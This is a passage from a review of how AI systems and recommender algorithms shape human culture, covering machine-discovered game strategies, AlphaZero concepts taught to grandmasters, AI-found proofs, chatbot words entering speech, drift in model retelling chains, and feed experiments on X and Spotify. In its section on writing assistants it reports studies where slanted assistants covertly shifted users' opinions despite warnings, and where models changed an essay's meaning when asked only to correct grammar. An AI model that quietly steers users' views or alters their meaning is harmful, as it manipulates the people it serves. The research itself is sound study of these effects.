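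In the new network, players could reach the best rewards only after three losses of 50 points each. A player who accepted these losses could then earn 400 points a move and reach a total of 2,650, compared with at most 2,000 for a player who always took the best immediate reward. The machines, trained by reinforcement learning, settled on the better strategy within about five minutes, after up to 20,000 practice rounds. One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found it.

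From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one as a cultural model. The player then watched that model solve four networks, repeated each solution and tried the same network alone. Nine in ten of the first learners chose a machine. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. The strategy died out in the other six.

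Players in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than the others in the first generation of learners and 229 more in the last. They had learned a general strategy, because every network they saw was new. Between 30 and 50 percent of them described the strategy in writing, though they knew later players would not see their descriptions.

By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations could trace their learning back to a machine through a chain of chosen models, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy. Most people had picked the best model available, as selection requires, but the strategy still disappeared when too few of them learned it.

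### What made the difference

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change human culture. The discovery must be hard enough to find that people would miss it, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. They tested these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 learners. The better strategy disappeared when it was difficult to transmit, when learners were bad at telling successful demonstrators from unsuccessful ones, and when luck added noise to the scores.

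The range of difficulty between too easy and too hard can be narrow. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The team adjusted the final task to fall between the two. The result in nine of 15 populations is therefore evidence that people can keep a machine's discovery, but weak evidence of how often they will do so elsewhere.

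Variants also spread more easily when they fit how people already think. Guilbeault and colleagues describe transmission experiments in which a minority variant beat the majority's because it suited human thinking better. Other advantages can outweigh a poor fit. Both Brinkmann experiments required people to accept losses they would rather avoid, but the lesson lasted only in the second. That experiment also offered a choice of models, practice on four networks, a large and obvious reward, and three machines instead of one. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can say which contributed most to the lasting effect.

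### Teaching grandmasters

If learnability is the bottleneck, better teaching should help. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and much of what it learned exists only as numbers inside its neural network.

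The team looked for directions in those numbers that could explain a plan. Suppose AlphaZero considers two lines of play and prefers the first. Let *z*⁺ be the network's internal activity at some step of the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity at the same step of the rejected one. The method finds a vector *v*, with as few large entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Such a vector is a candidate concept, something that the preferred line has more of. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program learn to play such positions, and if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games.

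Four grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on 13 of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from none to five out of 12, while another improved only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

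In one plan, AlphaZero advanced the pawn in front of its own king to gain space. A grandmaster who studied the plan called the idea "not natural", but went from solving none of the four puzzles on it to solving two.

The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. They also did not test the grandmasters again later, so the study shows that experts can pick up a machine's ideas within an experiment, but not whether they go on to use or teach them.

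An earlier and longer version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives reason for doubt. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies. If so, the grandmasters had learned the variant without adopting it. The study failed to teach one concept, which involved gaining space while behind in pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in the last, perhaps because human players rank the same considerations differently.

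### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics has the clear test that search needs, because a computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced several proofs that specialists had long failed to find.

Two of the results concern textbook problems. One, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. The standard methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, respectively. After decades without a real improvement, researchers assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, discovered an algorithm that proves the assumption false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams,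 2026) gives the new exponents as 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. Theorists saw value in the result because it showed that a belief central to their field was wrong.

Unlike move 37, the algorithm consists largely of familiar parts. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and leaves out steps needed only for entries that were not requested. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Researchers had also spent years showing how to convert one problem into another, mostly to prove that problems were hard. Those conversions now turned one fast algorithm into faster algorithms for many problems.

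Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm and found further uses for it. Within the same month, Karingula and Lovett (2026) published a simpler argument in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. In their version, each wanted entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product specific to that entry. The pool is small compared with the number of entries, so each shared product is used for several entries. They accepted weaker exponents than the original ones in exchange for a proof that is easier to follow. They also used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications and refined the proof with ChatGPT.

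In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method of multiplying matrices, found by an AI system, and outside researchers have since proved the result again, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

Shortly before these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies pursue such problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and the other medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that treating famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics.

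In their objection, they distinguish two ways a proof can enter a culture. Mathematicians can cite a theorem and build on it without knowing why it is true, or they can learn the idea behind the proof and use it elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues make a similar distinction about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. Biologists use its predictions but have not so far gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold. People who rely on a tool this way may also lose skills of their own.

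A computer-checked proof can be correct and still teach very little. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the work took about eleven days and left no step unproved. The proof runs to 13 million lines, which would take five months to read nonstop at one line a second. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said that it tells us nothing about mathematics. Little is lost in this case because people already had a proof they could study. If a new theorem were proved only in this form, people could trust the proof without learning anything from it.

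The 3SUM result shows that people can come to understand a machine's discovery within weeks. This happened because experts had cared about the problem for years and chose to spend time on the result. If a machine proves a minor theorem, there may never be anyone willing to rewrite the proof.

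## Chatbots as sources people learn from

Go professionals studied the machines' moves to win, but people can also pick up habits from a chatbot without trying to. Word choices are the easiest of these habits to count. If someone starts saying "delve" after months of reading it in ChatGPT's answers, the chatbot has served as a cultural model, as a parent or teacher might.

Written text is poor evidence for this kind of learning, because a writer can paste in a paragraph containing "delve" without adding the word to her own vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied conversation instead in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. A much larger July 2026 version of their study covers podcasts up to April of that year.

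### Finding a chatbot's words in human speech

The team first worked out which words ChatGPT favours. They gave human-written scientific abstracts to three versions of the model and asked it to polish, improve or clarify them. For each word they compared the share of abstracts that contained it before and after editing. If that share is *p*, the odds of finding the word are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

GPT score = ln(odds after editing) − ln(odds before editing)

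If a word appears in 1 percent of the originals and 10 percent of the edited versions, its odds rise elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9, so its score is ln 11, or 2.4. "Delve" scores above 4, so editing raised its odds more than fiftyfold.

The team next estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course over the six years before the release. The mix for "delve" in science and technology podcasts is about 24 percent "arc", 20 percent "dose" and 16 percent "convey", with smaller amounts of words such as "trauma" and "Mars". The team excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people might say a word like "explore" less often now that they say "delve". They also used only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. The estimated effect of ChatGPT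 is the gap that opens between the use of "delve" and that of its mix after November 2022.

Some podcast hosts read from a script, which a chatbot may have written. So the team kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, then ran a classifier that judges from the audio whether speech is spontaneous, with about 90 percent accuracy. To train it, three people had rated about 400 episodes, listening for fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. Of 1.4 million candidate episodes, 824,634 passed, totaling 737,083 hours. The team also removed false matches, such as mentions of Taylor Swift from the count for "swift".

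### The rise of "delve"

The table gives Yakura and colleagues' estimates of the difference between the actual use of "delve" and its synthetic control, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 – April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
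| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Mixed sample of all topics | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise of "delve" in science podcasts is hard to attribute to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 100 other words, as if ChatGPT had favoured each of them, none departed as far from its own synthetic control as "delve" did. The rise had clearly disappeared by the end of 2025, but it is less certain that the word fell below its old level. The interval for science podcasts at that point includes zero, and only the mixed sample gives reasonable evidence of such a fall.

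Words other than "delve" also spread. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common in science podcasts relative to their controls. The increase was clear for 13 of those 28, while two of the 36 clearly declined. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" became more common and have stayed so. Oddly, the words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

ChatGPT may only have amplified an existing trend. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, point out that many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, much as "touch base" and "awesome" once did. A synthetic control partly accounts for this, because it compares a word that is already rising with a control that is also rising. Yakura and colleagues also tested each of 28 earlier months as a false release date, and the top words' trends didn't change at any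 of them. So even if these words were already becoming fashionable, something sped up their rise when ChatGPT arrived.

Anderson and colleagues used a much smaller sample of 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022. Twenty chatbot-associated words became about 23 percent more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. "Boast" more than doubled. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the larger study's figure, but only from about 30 uses to 50, which could be chance. Anderson and colleagues found that "crucial" fell by a quarter, while Yakura and colleagues found it rising relative to its control. Both findings could be right, because a word can become rarer and still decline less than words with a similar past.

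All of these podcasts are in English, and their hosts and guests are not typical speakers. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) has since listed words that language models overuse in many other languages, but it tracks them in written news rather than speech. The podcasts also cannot show where a speaker learned a word. She may have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, or from an email that a colleague had edited with ChatGPT.

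### A guessing game

Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough by itself to change people's word choice. In their experiment, 496 people played a game in which they saw six pictures and questioned a chatbot to find out which one it was describing. They then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", and randomly assigned which words each player encountered.

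During the game, players used a word 61 percent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17 percent of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58 and 23 percent. When asked at the end which of two words they preferred for a picture, players picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Only 15 players, or 3 percent, had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

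Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot merely anticipated what people would have said anyway. But the whole experiment took place in one session, and the players already knew both words in each pair. They were also describing the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have kept to what they thought was the game's vocabulary. This objection applies less to the question about preference, where the effect was much smaller.

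Yakura and colleagues suggest that people adopt ChatGPT's words because they sound articulate. That may be true of "delve", but the experiment doesn't support this explanation. It used word pairs with no strong difference in formality, and repetition was enough for people to adopt a word. The researchers also note that the effect is about as large as in studies of two people talking. In this respect, a chatbot seems fairly similar to a human conversation partner, except that it talks to many more people.

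### One speaker and many listeners

To test the effect of that number, the researchers simulated 2,000 speakers with about six contacts each. A tenth of the speakers started out using a certain variant. At each step, a speaker usually copied a random contact, but one time in 200 the speaker ignored their contacts and used the variant with a probability of 10 percent, its starting share. The researchers then added a hub that always used the variant and connected it to between 0.5 and 10 percent of the speakers. The hub spread the variant much further than an ordinary speaker who also always used it, even among people who weren't connected to the hub.

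A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the hub reaches 2 percent of the speakers, each of whom now has seven contacts. In each round, about 0.3 percent of all speakers copy the hub and 0.5 percent go back to the starting mix. Everyone else copies other speakers, which changes who uses the variant but leaves its expected share about the same. In the long run, the share should settle near (0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.8, or roughly 40 percent, which is about four times its starting level even though 98 percent of speakers never talk to the hub.

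However, this hub never changes its vocabulary and the simulated speakers never turn against it, whereas both seem to have happened with "delve".

### Why "delve" fell back

By 2024, newspapers and social media had made "delve" a well-known mark of machine writing, so speakers may have begun to avoid it. Developers also changed the models. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. The figure was 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o, and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than people do.

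The timing gives some support to avoidance. Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, shortly after GPT-4o became free. GPT-4o multiplies the odds of the word by 40, so its users were still seeing far more of it from the model than from other people. When a model stops overusing a word, people's use should return to its old level without falling any lower. GPT-5 slightly underuses "delve", which could pull use about 30 percent below that level if people copied it completely. The mixed sample shows a drop of 35 percent, but the interval is too wide to support much of an argument.

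Studies of academic writing disagree about why some typical chatbot words have become less common. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Eleven of 17 such words more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those eleven had dropped below their old level by 2026. The paper considers whether writers were avoiding the words but favours the explanation that newer models stopped producing them. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta that words such as "delve" fell soon after they became notorious, while less famous chatbot words kept rising. Geng and Trotta concluded that writers were adapting. A new model would not produce that pattern by accident, though it might if developers had targeted the notorious words.

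To separate the two causes, researchers need words affected by only one of them. If models stop using a word that nobody has written articles about, and people then stop saying it, the models are responsible. If people drop a word known for being overused by models while the models keep overusing it, the cause is avoidance. An experimenter could also give writers drafts from GPT-3.5 and test whether those who know the reputation of "delve" delete it more often than those who don't.

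GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier chatbots did, yet "boast" and "meticulous" remain elevated in podcast speech. This suggests that current exposure isn't all that matters, since use of these words should otherwise be falling too, although speech may take time to change.

If avoidance is the main cause, people can resist a chatbot's influence, but only for words they have learned to recognise, and almost nobody in the guessing game recognised any. If changes to the models are the main cause, whether such words become more or less common depends on decisions at a few companies.

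### What happens to a text as models retell it

Chatbots also pass on stories, news and arguments, though rarely word for word. Psychologists have long studied how people retell stories by using versions of the telephone game, in which each person retells a story heard from the one before. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield replaced the people with a language model and found that it favoured similar kinds of content to human storytellers.

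Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, ran language models in one chain of 50 retellings and in several small networks. In the chain, the story hardly changed for long stretches between sudden rewrites, and it stayed close to one form from about the 14th to the 41st retelling. In networks of ten models, the stories grew more alike over ten rounds, fastest when every model could read every other model's story. Models told to make their stories as different as possible did not converge in this way. The team called these results preliminary, with only five runs of each network, and published a further study in 2025.

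Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built on this work in *Lost Before Translation*, using many more chains and making them much longer. They wrote a short news article about a city renovating its libraries and passed it through 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each given only the previous copy's text. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details, of which about nine survived on average. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. The city's name survived in every chain, and the project's cost usually did too. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within three steps, so a budget that was "likely to increase" could become one that would increase.

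A second test used ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten were within about 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4. The tentative versions had become firmer and the certain ones milder, as they would if the process had an attractor. This is roughly what Griffiths and Kalish's proof suggested for a text passed repeatedly through one model, although the versions that began as assertive still ended very slightly higher than the others.

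The final texts lost much of the disagreement in the originals. By a keyword count, the final versions of a text that presented three views on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average. All the originals acknowledged that every approach has costs, but only 59 percent of the final texts did. The models tended to replace wording such as "one perspective emphasizes" with talk of frameworks and pillars, without clearly taking a side.

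These chains are not quite a fair test of retelling, because the instruction at every step was to share "the important parts", and a person who followed it would drop details too. A better test would vary the wording, as *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) did when it removed every mention of accuracy from the instructions for a telephone game with chains of 15 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used a single model and ran no human chains for comparison. Mixing models may not help much, however, since *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding more models or languages to a chain of repeated translations often made the distortion worse.

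There is also evidence that models change a text's meaning when nobody has asked for a summary. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student-style essays collected in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. They moved the essays a long way in a common direction, whereas human revisions of the same essays made smaller changes in varied directions.

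Readers may not object to texts that have been through the chain. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, people rated these texts as more credible and more polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### Opinions that come with the suggestions

A writing assistant can influence what its users think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

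*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. In about 1,290 writing sessions, people who used a positive or critical assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, and which topics they covered depended on the assistant's slant. Someone who had planned to write about keeping in touch with relatives might accept a suggestion about addiction and continue from there.

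*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments, published in *Science Advances*, in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues measured the effect. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those given autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less, so receiving suggestions while writing evidently had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

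The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. These people selected themselves into the group, so comparing them with the control group could be misleading. But people who disagreed with the assistant were presumably more likely to refuse its help, which should have made any shift harder to detect.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Most thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. This is a problem for the idea that people can protect themselves by avoiding what they recognise, as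 they may have done with "delve", because opinions moved even among people who had been told what to look for.

Nobody yet knows why the opinions change. People may adjust their views to match what they have just written, infer their views from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. People also don't always adopt a model's slant. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people writing stories with a language model kept to gender stereotypes even when the model suggested words that went against them.

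It is also unclear how long the changes last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on duration, though it studied conversation instead of writing. It reports a British follow-up with about 520 people, two weeks after they talked with a language model. Their perceptions of refugees no longer differed significantly from those of a comparison group. People who had done a role-play with the model still showed slightly more support for refugees, but only in an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple testing.

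Effects measured two weeks after one conversation are a poor guide to the effects on people who use the same assistant every day. Also, if someone posts an argument that her assistant suggested and then goes back to her old view, the post stays online, where other people can still learn from it.

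## Selection by recommender systems

People can learn only from the posts they see, and on large platforms a recommender system usually determines which posts those are. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users of X (formerly Twitter) for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, and 76 percent of them were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default. It reorders posts from the accounts a person follows, hides some of those posts and adds others from accounts the person doesn't follow.

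### How a system picks what people see

A recommender system gathers candidate items, predicts how likely the user is to respond to each, ranks them by that prediction and shows the top few. It then records what the user does and uses the record to improve its later predictions.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) describes a simple recommender system that a large retailer ran on its Canadian website in 2013. The software calculated how similar each pair of products was, based on which customers had viewed or bought both in the previous 60 days. When a customer opened a product's page, the software looked for similar products, took the customer's history into account, dropped anything they had already viewed or bought, and showed the best matches, usually six. It recalculated the similarities every three days, so customers' responses to one set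 of suggestions influenced later ones.

Social media feeds usually rank posts by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of different responses. Suppose a feed counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A post that 10 percent of viewers would like and 1 percent would reply to scores 0.2. A post that only 4 percent would like but 3 percent would reply to scores 0.34 and ranks higher, although many of the replies may be angry. The choice of weights therefore affects which variants spread, even if every prediction is accurate.

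A recommender system that relies on past purchases can't suggest a product that nobody has bought, however much some customers would like it.

Like content filtering and popularity ranking, collaborative filtering resembles a social learning strategy, in this case learning from people like oneself. But users never meet the people whose choices the system passes on, so they cannot allow for those people's particular tastes, as they could when copying the film choices of a friend who loves musicals.

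### Popularity raised to a power

Suppose half the cooks on a recipe site make tomato sauce with carrot, 30 percent make it with sugar and 20 percent make it plain. The site shows each sauce in proportion to its current share, *p*, raised to a power *g*:

exposure of sauce *i* = *p*ᵢ^*g* / (*p*₁^*g* + *p*₂^*g* + *p*₃^*g*)

If cooks make whatever they see, each round's exposures become the next round's shares. The table gives the percentages for carrot, sugar and plain.

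| *g* | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42, 32, 26 | 35, 33, 32 |
| 1 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 2 | 66, 24, 11 | 98, 2, under 0.1 |

Each round raises the ratio between any two sauces' shares to the power *g*. When *g* is 2, the ratio of carrot to sugar grows from 5:3 to 25:9 in one round. When *g* is 0.5, the ratios move closer to 1 each round, so the three sauces approach equal shares.

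When *g* is 2, a cook who picks at random from what the site shows makes the carrot sauce 66 percent of the time, although only half of all cooks make it. The population then behaves as if it were conformist in the strict sense, even if no cook wants to conform. When *g* is 1, the site reproduces random copying, and only drift changes the shares. When *g* is below 1, the site favours rare variants.

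This works only to the extent that people adopt what they see. If cooks taste the sauces before choosing, a good one can survive poor placement. When *g* is 2, the plain sauce gets about 11 percent of the exposure, so to keep its 20 percent share, its viewers must adopt it slightly more than twice as often as viewers of the other two sauces adopt those.

Real recommender systems have no single setting for *g*. A best-seller list behaves as if *g* were high, because readers look mostly at the top. Collaborative filtering can behave like a separate best-seller list for each group of similar users, which makes people within a group more alike while the groups stay different.

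### Eight histories of the same songs

In real markets, nobody can tell whether a hit would become a hit again if history were rerun. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the results of running an artificial market several times. The market was a website, Music Lab, that let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

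A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment and with the most downloaded first in the second.

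In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict, meaning that a song's share of downloads differed more, on average, between two worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which ranked songs by popularity.

Salganik and colleagues used the independent group's choices to measure each song's appeal. They reported that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Some songs got ahead because of who happened to arrive first, and the counts then gave later visitors a reason to choose them. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds could easily have assumed that its most popular songs were the best.

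The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the page layout changed along with the order of the songs, and 74 percent of the second group were female, compared with 36 percent of the first. But *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of the counts directly by inverting the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most of the songs given false popularity became more or less popular to match it over time.

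### When shoppers explore and the market narrows

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) worked out mathematically, in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, what this kind of feedback does in the long run. In their model, a shop sells two products, white and black. Without suggestions, a fraction *p* of customers would buy white. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more, which is what the recipe site would do with a very large *g*, and each customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

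*p*(1 − *r*) + *r* when white is ahead, and *p*(1 − *r*) when it is behind.

If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, these chances are 85 and 35 percent. White's share of sales settles at 85 percent in about 73 percent of cases and at 35 percent in the rest. In the latter cases, black gets ahead early by chance and keeps 65 percent of the market, although 70 percent of customers would have bought white if left alone. This could not happen if customers followed fewer than about 29 percent of the recommendations, because white would then sell to more than half of customers even while it was behind.

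The model treats all customers as alike, so Fleder and Hosanagar also ran simulations with 50 customers and 50 products placed on a map of tastes. Customers preferred products close to them on the map but knew about only some of them. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

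| What the shop recommends | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The favourite of similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, with popular products marked down | 0.74 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 |
| The worst seller | 0.45 |

When popular products were marked down, the average customer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, yet overall sales became slightly more concentrated. Customers were discovering new products, but often the same ones as other customers. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues give an example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. If four people who each consume one item, A, B, C and D respectively, all switch to consuming both A and B, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but nobody consumes C or D any more.

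The retailer's two-week experiment in August 2013 tested this on 1,138,238 visitors. One randomly chosen group saw products that similar customers had bought, another saw products that similar customers had viewed, and the majority saw no recommendations. Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling product subcategory accounted for 5.6 percent of purchases, compared with 2.2 percent without recommendations, and the top five accounted for 14.5 percent, compared with 10.0 percent.

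With recommendations, individual customers in Lee and Hosanagar's study bought from more combinations of subcategories, and the range of what they bought did not clearly narrow. In films, the category the study examined most closely, individual purchases became more varied while the leading genre gained 11 percentage points of market share. Niche products sold more copies than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

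The evidence about individuals is weak because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. The experiment may also have understated the feedback. Fewer than a quarter of visitors saw recommendations, so most of the data for the next round of recommendations came from people the system had not influenced.

### Podcasts and songs on Spotify

An experiment on Spotify in April and May 2019 had the opposite result. It showed a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on the music they listened to. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own sex, age group and country.

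The personalized row increased podcasts played per user by 28.9 percent. Users listened to a narrower range of categories, but their listening differed more from one user to another. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity may explain why these results conflict with those of the retail experiment.

The comparison groups probably matter too. The retailer compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared personalized recommendations with a popularity list. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, the same recommender made sales more concentrated than they were with no recommendations (0.81 against 0.72) but less concentrated than with a best-seller list (0.81 against 0.85). Personalization may therefore concentrate cultural consumption where people used to find things for themselves and spread it out where everybody followed the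 charts.

Spotify also did not update the podcast recommendations during the experiment, and the row showing them disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast. The experiment therefore measured the effects of one set of suggestions, without the feedback that drives concentration in the models. These effects faded quickly when the experiment ended.

Evidence on music from the same period is observational. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the songs in each user's listening were. Users listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when they followed algorithmic recommendations, and those whose listening became more varied over time had shifted away from recommendations. Users with varied listening were also less likely to leave the service and more likely to become paying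 subscribers. These correlations do not prove that algorithms narrow taste or that variety keeps customers, because people with varied tastes may already rely less on recommendations and like the service more.

*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) examined how people's listening changed when they adopted Spotify. They listened to a wider selection of music, which by itself makes overlap between any two people more likely. After adjusting for this, the study found that listeners had become less alike.

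### Outrage and approval

Feeds can also change norms, people's sense of what is usual and acceptable. On X in 2023, the median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts. Someone who uses the algorithmic feed to judge how people talk on X sees mostly unusually popular posts.

Users also learn from the response to their own posts. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users who received likes and shares for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later. This is ordinary learning from reward and would occur without any algorithm. Ranking can strengthen this effect, because a post that rises in the feed reaches more people who might approve of it. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, people who see a lot of outrage then come to overestimate how much others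 value it.

In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those that a chronological feed would have shown. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, so clicks and replies were a poor guide to what people wanted to see.

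### Turning a feed's algorithm on and off

Finding out whether a feed changes people requires an experiment, because an audit shows only what the feed promotes. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran such an experiment on X without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

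The people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment show the effect of turning the algorithm on. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
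- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

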